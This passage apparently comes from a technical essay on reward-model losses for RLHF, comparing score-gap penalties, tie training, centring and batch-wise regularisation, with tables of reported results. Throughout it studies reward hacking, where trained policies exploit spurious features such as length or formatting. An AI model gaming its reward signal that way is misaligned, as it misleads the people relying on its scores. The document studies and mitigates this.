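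Smoothing and the squared penalty also treat mistakes differently. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −3, the plain loss corrects it with a push of 0.95. Smoothing reduces that push to 0.90 because the label might be wrong. The squared penalty raises it to 1.01 because it pulls every gap towards zero from either side. Smoothing therefore suits a developer who distrusts the labels, while the squared penalty suits one who trusts them but wants to keep the scores in a narrow range.

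### IPO and labels that never vary

The best-known argument against unlimited gaps comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It starts from the policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty of size β. For two answers to one prompt, that policy satisfies

π(chosen) / π(rejected) = [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)] · exp(Δ / β)

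where π_ref is the starting model. If everyone prefers the chosen answer, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite Δ. The policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large β is. On this pair the KL penalty has no effect.

Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of people would prefer the chosen answer, even three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to the log-odds scale itself. On that scale, raising a preference from 97% to 99% counts slightly more than raising one from 50% to 75%, so training may emphasise near-certain preferences as much as uncertain ones.

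Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is a squared loss with a target:

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. With β = 0.1 the target is h = 5, so the goal is to multiply those odds by about 148 and no more.

DPO defines a policy's implicit score gap as Δ = βh. IPO's target is always Δ = 0.5, which makes it a version of the squared margin loss that did worse than the plain loss in *Skywork-Reward*. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A, the best gap is p − 0.5. This gap rises linearly with agreement, from 0.25 for a 75% majority to a maximum of 0.5 when annotators are unanimous. IPO ignores stated preference strength because every pair has the same target.

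In practice the argument applies mainly to DPO, where the pair loss trains the policy directly and nothing else limits the gap. A separately trained reward model is less vulnerable because, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, such models usually underfit. The ideal scores would be infinite, but training never reaches them, so the gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. They consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the final policy close to its starting model.

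By this argument, a developer with a separate reward model has only a weak reason to add a gap penalty, because a single pass over the data may already limit the gaps. The reason is stronger if the reward model trains long enough to fit its labels almost perfectly. The paper's experiments compare IPO with DPO on small illustrative problems, not on language models.

### A limit that depends on the two answers

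A constant λ treats all pairs alike. Zhou and colleagues instead give each pair its own limit M, in what they call a Prior Constraints-based Reward Model:

L = −log σ(Δ) − log σ(M − Δ)

The first term pushes the gap above zero and the second pushes it below M. They balance at M/2, so that is the best gap for a pair with a fixed label. The gap can still exceed M, but the penalty grows as it does.

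M is small when the two answers are alike. The researchers tried two measures of likeness, S, and neither needs any extra annotation. One divides the shorter answer's length by the longer answer's. The other compares the two answers' embeddings from BERT, a small language model, and so reflects their meaning. The limits are

M = 10/(S + 0.001) − 5 for length, and M = 20/(S + 0.001) − 15 for meaning

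The best score gap is 2.5 when two answers are equally long and 7.5 when one is twice as long as the other.

The length rule looks risky because annotators often favour longer answers, and the rule allows the widest gaps where the lengths differ most. The similarity rule allows only a narrow gap for near-misses such as the two prime-factor programs, where APLOT and NormBT would push the scores apart more strongly.

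Zhou and colleagues trained reward models for dialogue and for summarisation, then trained policies on them with PPO. As controls, they used a fixed limit for all pairs and a random limit for each pair. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against reference answers.

| Limit on the gap | Accuracy, dialogue | Accuracy, summaries | Policy win rate, dialogue | Policy win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
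| None (plain loss) | 54.9 | 72.2 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Random | 54.1 | 71.7 | 59.8 | 50.5 |
| Fixed | 54.4 | 71.7 | 60.7 | 52.2 |
| From length | 55.9 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 71.9 |
| From meaning | 56.5 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 |

The gains over the plain loss are small. The dialogue test had 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a gain of 2.5 points could be chance. The accuracy gain in dialogue also depends on the choice of constants, and the researchers reported the best of the ten combinations they tried. Nine of the ten beat the plain loss when the limit was based on length, but only four did when it was based on meaning.

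The limit also probably had little effect on dialogue. The plotted score gaps for that task lie between 0 and 0.4. At these gaps, even the tightest limit removes less than 3% of the push. Unless gaps were much wider on the training pairs, the model with the limit had almost the same loss as the model without it. The summarisation gaps were larger, up to about 4, so the limit could matter there.

The most striking result is the fixed limit's 18-point drop in the summarisation win rate, after a drop of only half a point in accuracy. A badly chosen size for the limit, or an unstable PPO run, seems a more likely cause than limiting all gaps equally. The fixed limit had one of the lowest win rates, but the limit with the highest win rate hardly varied either. The plotted similarities in meaning run from 0.9 to 1, which gives best gaps between 2.5 and 3.6.

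### Why a uniform penalty can't pick out spurious features

There is a better argument against uniform penalties. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., ICML 2026) models a score as a weighted sum of causal and spurious features. Causal features determine how good an answer is, while spurious features, such as length, only tend to accompany good answers in the training data.

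Take one feature with weight θ. Let μ be the average amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on that feature, and v the average squared difference. For small gaps,

−log σ(Δ) ≈ log 2 − Δ/2 + Δ²/8

so the average loss is about log 2 − θμ/2 + θ²v/8, and the best weight is

θ = 2μ / v

If chosen answers are longer on average, length gets a positive weight, whether or not anyone cares about length. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result for many features, which may be correlated. A spurious feature can also gain weight because it correlates with a causal one, even if its own average is the same in chosen and rejected answers. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of μ and v more precise.

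Now add λΔ² to the loss. The squared term becomes θ²v(1/8 + λ), and the best weight becomes

θ = 2μ / (v · (1 + 8λ))

The penalty divides every weight by 1 + 8λ, even when the features are correlated. With λ = 0.1 the divisor is 1.8, so weights of 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for length under the plain loss would become 0.5 and 0.17. Length still counts a third as much as quality. No pair changes order, and for the policy this is equivalent to a larger KL penalty. Label smoothing has the same limitation in this approximation, since it multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ε.

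At wider gaps the shrinkage is no longer even, and the penalty reduces wide gaps more than narrow ones. This helps if a spurious feature causes the widest gaps, but does harm if they belong to answers like the tenfold overdose of paracetamol. The term λΔ² cannot distinguish the two cases, so a developer who wants to change which features affect the scores, and not only how large the scores are, has to get that information from another source.

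### Penalising gaps only between equally good answers

Pairs of equally good answers are one source. Suppose two answers contain the same advice, but one is padded to twice the length. Any score gap between them is undeserved. If the training data labels each of the two as the winner half the time, the average loss on the pair is

−½ · log σ(Δ) − ½ · log σ(−Δ)

which is label smoothing with ε = 0.5. Its slope is ½ · tanh(Δ/2), so the best gap is zero. For small gaps the loss is close to log 2 + Δ²/8, which is a disparity penalty with λ = 0.125 that applies to this pair and no others. For wide gaps the pull levels off at 0.5, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate training.

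In the one-feature model, let a share α of the training pairs be ordinary ones and the rest ties, and let t be the average squared difference in length within the ties. The best weight on length is then

θ = 2αμ / (αv + (1 − α)t)

When 30% of the pairs are ties between answers of very different lengths (t = 5v), the weight on length falls to 32% of its former value. If quality and length are uncorrelated, the weight on quality doesn't change, because tied answers don't differ in quality. A quality weight of 0.9 stays at 0.9, while a length weight of 0.3 falls to about 0.10. The uniform penalty reduced them to 0.5 and 0.17.

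Moya and colleagues call this tie training. They prove that, for small score gaps and under a regularity condition, adding ties never increases the contribution of spurious features to the gap, and reduces it if the ties differ in the features the model is using. When causal and spurious features are correlated, ties also change the causal weights. In a simulation with such a correlation, ties moved these weights about 80% of the way to the values that training on the causal features alone would give.

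In their main experiment, a language model with one billion parameters learned from 5,000 pairs to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality, but in the training data they correlated with it almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the model on new pairs where that correlation was intact, absent or reversed.

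| Training data | Correlation intact | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, spurious features in line with quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, strong contrast in spurious features | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

All three models scored about 92% on familiar data, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed any of this. The models in the second and third rows used equal numbers of ties, so the 10-point difference between them in the reversed test can't come from extra data. In a separate series with five random seeds, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties. About half of that gain came from the first 10% of ties.

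The hotel model learned through DPO, but the mathematics covers reward models as a special case. Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network to score simulated data that mixed causal and spurious features. Without ties, its accuracy when the correlation was reversed was about 25%, worse than guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, it reached about 70%.

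These tests are relevant to reward hacking because a policy can break correlations, for instance by adding length without adding quality. The reversed test measures how badly a model ranks answers once that happens. However, it tests only ranking, and it uses artificial data where the researchers knew which features were spurious and built the ties to match.

### Which ties to use, and who decides that they are ties

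Ordinary datasets contain ties that developers throw away, as Nvidia did with HelpSteer2 and Skywork did for its image-and-text reward model. Developers could instead keep these pairs for tie training, treating both orders as equally likely, as long as the answers are close in quality. Moya and colleagues found in simulations that near-ties also work if the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference.

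However, the method relies on annotators judging ties correctly, so it can remove a correlation that the model picked up by accident but not a bias that the annotators share. If they overrate long answers, for example, the short answer in a tied pair will tend to be better than the long one. Training the model to score the two equally then teaches it that length makes up for quality.

Ties also differ greatly in how much they help. A tie changes nothing if the model's gap on it is already zero, and some ties do harm, because pulling their gap to zero shifts the shared weights in a way that makes the model rely more on other spurious features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first, measure its gap on every available tie, and retrain with the ties that have the widest gaps. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen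 this way gave 92.1% accuracy with the correlation reversed, against 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The method requires a pool of reliable ties, and how to build one from natural preference data remains an open question.

Random labels also don't remove the original bias from the data. The ordinary pairs still favour length, so the formula for θ never reaches zero while any of them remain. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs labelled in one direction only, calibrated to cancel the existing bias. This can remove more of the bias than random labels if the calibration is right. But its guarantee depends on an assumption about how style behaves across the dataset, and random labels are safer when that assumption fails.

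### Ties in a reward model for video

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also trained a generator on the resulting scores. Annotators watched one video at a time and marked it as a pass or a fail on criteria such as whether bodies looked deformed. The researchers built 350,000 pairs of one passing and one failing video, plus 150,000 pairs of two passing videos, which they treated as ties.

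The concern was the spread of scores among good videos. Pass–fail pairs push passing videos above failing ones but don't limit how far one passing video can score above another. If a harmless quirk earns some passing videos an unusually high score, the generator will learn to produce that quirk. The ties counter this by pulling the passing videos' scores together.

They used each reward model to train HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video generator. They then graded the results with two outside measures, a benchmark of how realistic people look and the motion-quality score from another reward model, VideoAlign.

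| Pairs used for the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human realism | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (generator before training) | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail only | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With pass–pass ties | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With pass–pass and fail–fail ties | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.069 |

The pass–pass ties more than doubled the gain in realism, while accuracy rose by 0.6 points. They also raised realism from 0.867 to 0.886 in a reward model with a different output layer. Neither outside measure was the training score, so these results are better evidence about reward hacking than accuracy would be. However, motion quality comes from a learned model that may have its own flaws.

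Adding fail–fail ties removed the benefit. Lian and colleagues had predicted this, because two failing videos can be bad to very different degrees, and calling them equal removes a score gap that should exist. That version also used a different loss for ties, so the data may not be the only cause. They suggest asking whether a shared "pass" means that two videos are equal in quality, or only that both cleared a threshold. A shared pass on "no deformed limbs" might mean equal quality, but a shared pass on "well written" would not.

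Another of their experiments is relevant to the uniform penalty. They added a second loss that treats each score as a prediction of pass or fail, which keeps the scores of passing and failing videos closer together. The average gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth, from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.3, but the generator trained on these scores did worse, with realism falling from 0.900 to 0.883 and motion quality from 0.330 to 0.115. The narrower gap may not fully explain this, because the added loss acts on individual scores and so also fixes their level. The result still fits the objection, since narrowing the gap between good and bad videos made the generator worse, whereas narrowing gaps between equally good videos improved it.

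## What do penalties on the level and spread of scores control?

A gap penalty leaves the level of the scores free. The centring term does the reverse, fixing the level and leaving a single pair's gap alone:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + η(r_c + r_r)²

With the egg scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and η = 0.01, the term adds 0.026 to the loss. With scores of 101.2 and 100.4, which have the same gap, it adds 406.

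### Where the centring term comes from

The term comes from *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who needed it to combine reward models. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the mean, median or minimum of their scores, so that one model's error is less likely to give a bad answer a high score.

The plain loss lets each model add its own constant to every answer to a prompt, and this can ruin the combination. Suppose three models agree on how the answers to the egg prompt compare, but their scores lie around −10, 0 and 10. The minimum is then always the first model's score, and the median is always the second's. Pulling the sum of each pair's scores towards zero brings the three models to a common level. (The paper's equation adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would encourage large sums. The plus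 sign is presumably a slip.)

Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01 for both of their tasks that used preference pairs and report no comparison with other values. Hugging Face recommends the same value but leaves the term off by default. It describes the term as a convenience, since developers often want scores that average zero and would otherwise subtract the average after training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the term as a remedy for the free constant. None of these sources reports a test of whether the term reduces reward hacking.

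Fixing the level of a single reward model's scores shouldn't reduce reward hacking. GRPO subtracts the average score of the answers to a prompt, so any constant added to all their scores cancels out. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers doesn't depend on the constant either.

*Helping or Herding?* also reports substantial reward hacking with the term in place. In one experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues trained chat policies on the scores of small centred reward models and used a much larger reward model as the gold reward. The gold reward reached 1.43 with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, but fell to 1.03 when they weakened the penalty to β = 0.05 and to −0.35 at β = 0.025. Averaging an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models raised the gold reward at β = 0.025 to 1.22.

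Even the ensembles did not remove every unwanted behaviour. In another run, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Centring did not prevent this. It may have helped a little, but the researchers trained no uncentred models for comparison.

### From one pair to three ranked answers

For an isolated pair, the sum and the gap can change independently. Setting r_c = Δ/2 and r_r = −Δ/2 gives any gap Δ with a sum of zero. The gradients for the egg pair also show this independence. The plain loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by 0.310 each. The centring term pulls both down by 2 · 0.01 · 1.6 = 0.032, so the pushes become 0.278 up and 0.342 down. They still add up to 0.620, so the gap widens as fast as under the plain loss.

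This changes when pairs overlap. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C. The two sums are zero only if

r_A = −r_B and r_C = −r_B

which makes A and C equal, although A should have the highest score and C the lowest. Training has to compromise. By symmetry, the best scores are d for A, 0 for B and −d for C. Each pair then has a gap of d and also a sum of d, so its loss is

−log σ(d) + ηd²

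This is the loss under a disparity penalty with λ = η. At η = 0.01 the best d is therefore 2.82, as in the previous section, and the gap between A and C is 5.64. Adding the pair A and C to the training data raises d only to 2.86.

The general case follows from expanding the squares. If a prompt has K answers and training uses every pair among them, the centring terms add up to

Σ (r_i + r_j)² = (K − 2) · Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)²

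where the sum on the left runs over pairs and those on the right run over answers. With two answers, the first term on the right disappears and only the level matters. With four answers, as in UltraFeedback, the penalty includes twice the sum of the squared scores, which limits their spread.

This effect may occur even in a dataset with one pair per prompt. The network shares its parameters across prompts, and an answer of middling quality may be chosen in one pair while a very similar answer is rejected in another. So a developer who turns on centring only to get convenient scores is probably also limiting the spread of those scores a little.

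Centring could reduce accuracy. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the centring coefficient from 0 to 0.1 in a 7-billion-parameter reward model for images and text, trained on about 200,000 pairs. Accuracy generally fell as the coefficient rose, so they left the term out of their final model. They don't explain the fall, and their highest coefficient is ten times the value Hugging Face recommends. They measured only accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether centring affects reward hacking.

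### Penalising squared scores

Some developers penalise each score separately by adding its square to the loss. This restrains level and spread at once, because

r_c² + r_r² = ½(r_c + r_r)² + ½(r_c − r_r)²

The first term on the right is the centring penalty and the second is the disparity penalty, and both have the same weight. A developer who penalises squared scores therefore can't adjust the two separately.

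*Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, uses this penalty in its helpfulness reward model:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + κ · (average squared score)

The average is over single answers, so a pair contributes κ(r_c² + r_r²)/2. By the identity, this is equivalent to using centring and disparity coefficients of κ/4 each. When κ = 0.01, the best gap for a unanimous pair is 3.91, with scores of about 1.96 and −1.96. Mistaking κ for λ would give a gap of 2.82.

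*Safe RLHF* says it uses the penalty to improve generalisation and make training more stable. This is an assertion about the reward model, not a test of whether the penalty reduces reward hacking. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used the same loss two years later, so the penalty has continued to be used beyond the original project.

### InternLM2's barrier and difficulty weight

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models from China, describes a firmer limit. Its reward model's loss includes a barrier,

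−0.02 · [log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)]

which rises to infinity as a score r approaches −5 or 5. The barrier pulls a score towards zero with a force of

0.04r / (25 − r²)

The barrier's force is only 0.0017 at a score of 1, but it grows to 0.018 at 4 and 0.20 at 4.9. For a score r near zero, the barrier is close to a constant plus 0.0008r², so it acts as a very weak penalty on squared scores. The barrier also keeps the gap between any two scores below 10.

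The developers wanted successive reward models to produce scores on the same scale so that they would not have to retune the reinforcement learning for each one. They don't present the barrier as a defence against reward hacking.

They combined it with a weight that depends on how hard the pair currently is for the model. They had 2.4 million training pairs, many of them easy, and wanted to avoid overfitting to the easy ones. The weight is

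w = (1 − 2 · max(0, σ(Δ) − ½))²

A pair that the model ranks against its label has a weight of 1. The weight drops to 0.29 when the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, and to 0.009 when the gap is 3 points. Unlike weighting by preference strength, this gives almost no influence to a pair rated "much better" once the model reaches that 3-point gap. It also gives full weight to a mislabelled pair that the model ranks correctly.

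The difficulty weight also slows the growth of gaps. In the earlier example of one pair whose gap could move freely, the gap reached 5.28 at t = 200 with the plain loss. With InternLM2's ranking loss, it reaches about 2.9 at the same point if the weight is differentiated too. The weight may limit the scores more than the barrier does. If the barrier applies in full to both scores, the best gap for a unanimous pair is about 5.2 with the plain loss and 2.8 with the difficulty-weighted loss.

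InternLM2's developers report no test of either term against reward hacking. Instead, they looked for new hacks after each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. When they found one, they built preference pairs that compared answers from early in the round with answers from late in it. According to *InternLM2 Technical Report*, 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop that hack. Baldo and colleagues added 15,000 pairs for a similar purpose and found that the policy developed different habits, which suggests why one round would not have been enough.

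The loss itself did not catch on. *Skywork-Reward* included the difficulty-weighted loss in the comparison that the plain loss won.

### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

The best evidence for restraining scores comes from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, an ICML paper. They began by asking how a reward model widens its gaps. In terms of the last layer's weights v and the answer's internal representation h, the score is

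r = ‖v‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between v and h. In the four models they examined, the length of v stayed close to its starting value of 1. Training therefore had to widen the gaps by changing h. They found that the distance between the two answers' representations grew during training and varied more and more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large distances.

They argue from this that too much variation in the length of h is the main source of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model improves on familiar data but stalls or gets worse on unfamiliar data. This is closer to overfitting than to reward hacking, although they also tested policies.

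Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in most experiments. The paper defines the penalty inconsistently. The printed formula squares the average score of the whole batch, but the printed gradient is proportional to each answer's own score, which matches a penalty that averages the squared scores. The two penalties behave very differently, as these invented batches of two pairs show. The centring column averages (r_c + r_r)² over the pairs.

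| Scores in the batch (chosen, rejected) | Centring penalty | Squared batch average | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (5, −5) and (5, −5) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| (6, 4) and (−4, −6) | 100 | 0 | 26 |
| (6, 4) and (6, 4) | 100 | 25 | 26 |

A penalty on the squared batch average fixes only the overall level of the scores, because it shifts them all by the same amount and puts no direct pressure on the gaps between them. Hong and colleagues explain BSR as a restraint on unusually large scores, and they found that it made the lengths of h vary less. Both the explanation and the finding fit only a penalty on the average squared score. If they used that penalty, BSR is essentially the one in *Safe RLHF*, with a better explanation and much better tests.

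For those tests they trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. They then compared the models' rankings with ArmoRM's in four settings:

- In the in-domain setting, the prompts were the training prompts, and the answers were new but came from the same 17 language models.
- In the prompt-disjoint setting, the prompts were new and the answers came from those 17 models.
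- In the response-disjoint setting, the prompts were familiar and the answers came from four other models.
- In the mutual-disjoint setting, both the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were new.

The table shows the plain loss first and BSR second. The in-domain figures are pair accuracy, and the others are Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

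| Reward model | In-domain | Prompt-disjoint | Response-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.813, 0.813 | 0.616, 0.620 | 0.512, 0.525 | 0.507, 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.842, 0.842 | 0.684, 0.685 | 0.560, 0.562 | 0.557, 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.848, 0.849 | 0.679, 0.702 | 0.620, 0.640 | 0.609, 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.850, 0.854 | 0.705, 0.720 | 0.592, 0.599 | 0.587, 0.611 |

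Without ties, a gain of 0.02 in τ puts one more pair in a hundred in the right order. BSR therefore raises accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average in the in-domain setting and 0.75 in the mutual-disjoint one. Both gains are small, but the gain is larger on unfamiliar data, as the diagnosis predicts. Unfamiliar writers are a bigger problem than the choice of loss. For the larger Qwen model with the plain loss, changing the writers as well as the prompts lowered τ from 0.705 to 0.587, which reduced the share of pairs in the right order from about 85% to 79%.

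The other losses they tried give the diagnosis mixed support. One adds −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r), which pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it. It did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons. Since this loss also fixes the level of the scores, level alone can't explain BSR's gains. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size, beat the plain loss in 5 of the 16. Dividing each gap by the overall size of its two scores should remove the problem of varying lengths most directly, but it also did worse than the plain loss in all 16. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of h carries useful information and should be constrained only lightly.

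They also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's preference data and tested them on RM-Bench. The worse answer has the more attractive style in the benchmark's hard pairs, and the better answer does in its easy pairs.

| BSR coefficient | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's own model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
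| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model seems to have relied less on style. That matters for reward hacking because a policy can easily produce attractive formatting without better content. Skywork trained the model in the first row, so it is an imperfect baseline, but the trend also holds across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained.

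This result is more encouraging than the argument in the previous section, where a uniform penalty shrank the weights on quality and style in the same proportion. That argument was based on the assumption that gaps are small. If BSR penalises squared scores, the best gap for a unanimous pair is 5.8 at a coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty acts mainly on very wide gaps. It could reduce the influence of style if style causes many of those gaps. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues didn't check which pairs had the widest gaps.

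In the first of two policy experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for five epochs on the scores of the larger Qwen reward models. With the plain reward model, the policy's score kept rising but its gold reward stalled in the second half of training. With BSR, the gold reward kept improving. This experiment tests whether BSR reduces reward hacking, and neither *Safe RLHF* nor *InternLM2 Technical Report* tests this for its own penalty. The evidence is limited because the paper plots only one training curve for each reward model, and the gold reward comes from a learned model that makes errors too.

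The level of the scores can't explain the difference. The training algorithm, RLOO, sampled two answers per prompt and rewarded each by its score minus the other's, so any constant added to both scores cancelled out. BSR must have helped by changing how the answers ranked or the size of the gaps between their scores.

The second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers and the win rate is corrected for length.

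| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with BSR | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 7% increase in win rate reported in the paper's abstract is relative to 8.41%, so the difference is only 0.61 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 40% cut in length is much more striking, and fits a reward model that rewards style less. However, the policy trained with the plain reward model did not write longer responses than its starting model, so the cut did not remove padding learned in training.

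In both experiments, the two policies trained with the same KL penalty, β = 0.05. Shrinking all the scores at a fixed β has the same effect as raising β, so BSR may have helped partly by keeping the policy closer to its starting model. Training a policy with the plain reward model and a larger β would have separated that effect from a better ranking of answers, but Hong and colleagues did not do this.

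## How do score gaps affect the policy trained on them?

If BSR shrank all the scores while β stayed the same, it also kept the policy closer to its starting model. We can calculate the size of this effect from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y) the starting model's probability of writing it. Training maximises

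J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) finds the maximum by rearranging this expression around a new policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J(π) gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

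Z does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For two answers a and b with score gap Δ = r_a − r_b, Z cancels, which leaves the odds formula behind the argument for IPO:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp(Δ / β)

At λ = 0.01, the best gap for a unanimous pair is about 2.8 without a margin and 5.2 with a margin of 3. At β = 1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by 16, and the second multiplies them by 181.

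The same arithmetic applies when the reward model is wrong. Suppose one reply in 10,000 from the starting model uses a trick that the reward model overrates, and all other replies have equal scores. At β = 1, the best policy uses the trick in 0.16% of replies if it adds 2.8 points to the score, and in 1.8% if it adds 5.2 points. Halving β to 0.5 raises these shares to 2.6% and 77%.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the odds formula to argue that only samples with misleading scores need a KL penalty. For image generators, it applies the penalty to the roughly 10% of samples that the main reward model ranks much higher than other reward models do, and reports that this was enough to prevent reward hacking.

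The formula also limits how reward hacking can change the policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that when scores are bounded, the best policy only reweights answers that the starting model could already write. For example, InternLM2's barrier keeps scores between −5 and 5, so at β = 1 the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most about 22,000.

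In practice, β is often much smaller than 1. At β = 0.05, the value in Hong and colleagues' policy experiments, a gap of 2.8 would multiply the odds by about 10²⁴. Training usually stops long before the odds change that much, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the policy's change than to the final policy.

### Rescaling every score is the same as changing β

Multiplying every score and β by the same number k multiplies the whole objective by k, so the best policy stays the same, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. Halving every score at a fixed β therefore leads to the same best policy as doubling β with the scores unchanged. The two objectives still differ by a constant factor, but optimisers such as Adam mostly cancel it.

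Dividing every score gap by the same factor has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by that factor. When gaps are small, a disparity coefficient of λ = 0.1 divides them all by 1.8, which for a policy trained at β = 0.05 is the same as raising β to 0.09. A developer can raise β without retraining the reward model.

Adjusting β to cancel a coefficient's average effect shows what else the coefficient does. The table shows the best gaps from earlier sections, with each column rescaled so that a pair with a 90% majority has the same gap as under the plain loss.

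| Share preferring A | Plain loss | Margin of 3 on every pair | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 2.80 |

A margin widens score gaps and a penalty narrows them, but once β is adjusted to compensate, both make slight majorities count for more relative to large ones. The penalty also still caps the gap on unanimous pairs. Margins that depend on preference strength also widen the gaps on clear pairs more than on near-ties, which adjusting β can't reproduce.

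Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example of how much unequal changes can matter. Suppose 99% of people prefer one answer to a reference answer, and 99.9% prefer another. A person might see little difference between the two, but their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.31, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second answer by 10. If training instead uses

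u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score, the factor is only 1.01. The transformation leaves the order of the answers unchanged but nearly removes the reward for improving an answer that is already very good.

They tested it with PPO at several values of β and plotted the policies' win rates against their KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed scores gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Because the comparison is between policies that moved about equally far from the starting model, a change in effective β can't easily explain the gain.

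### What survives each training method

Picking the best of n samples, as Meta did for Llama 3, uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however narrow its gaps. NormBT and APLOT improved the answers picked from about 400 samples, so they must have ordered the answers better.

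PPO can use raw scores, in which case the formula above applies. Some developers whiten the scores first, subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. A coefficient that halves every gap then has no effect at all, not even that of a larger β, because whitening restores the original scale before the KL penalty enters. (Normalising later in the calculation, after the code has combined the score with the KL penalty, doesn't do this, because it shrinks both together.)

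Whitening preserves the shape of the score distribution. A margin can split the scores into two peaks, as Llama 2's margins did. Suppose the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall standard deviation is then 3.04, so whitening shrinks a gap of 1 between two answers in the upper peak to 0.33. The policy then has a strong incentive to move an answer from the lower peak to the upper one and a weak incentive to improve it further.

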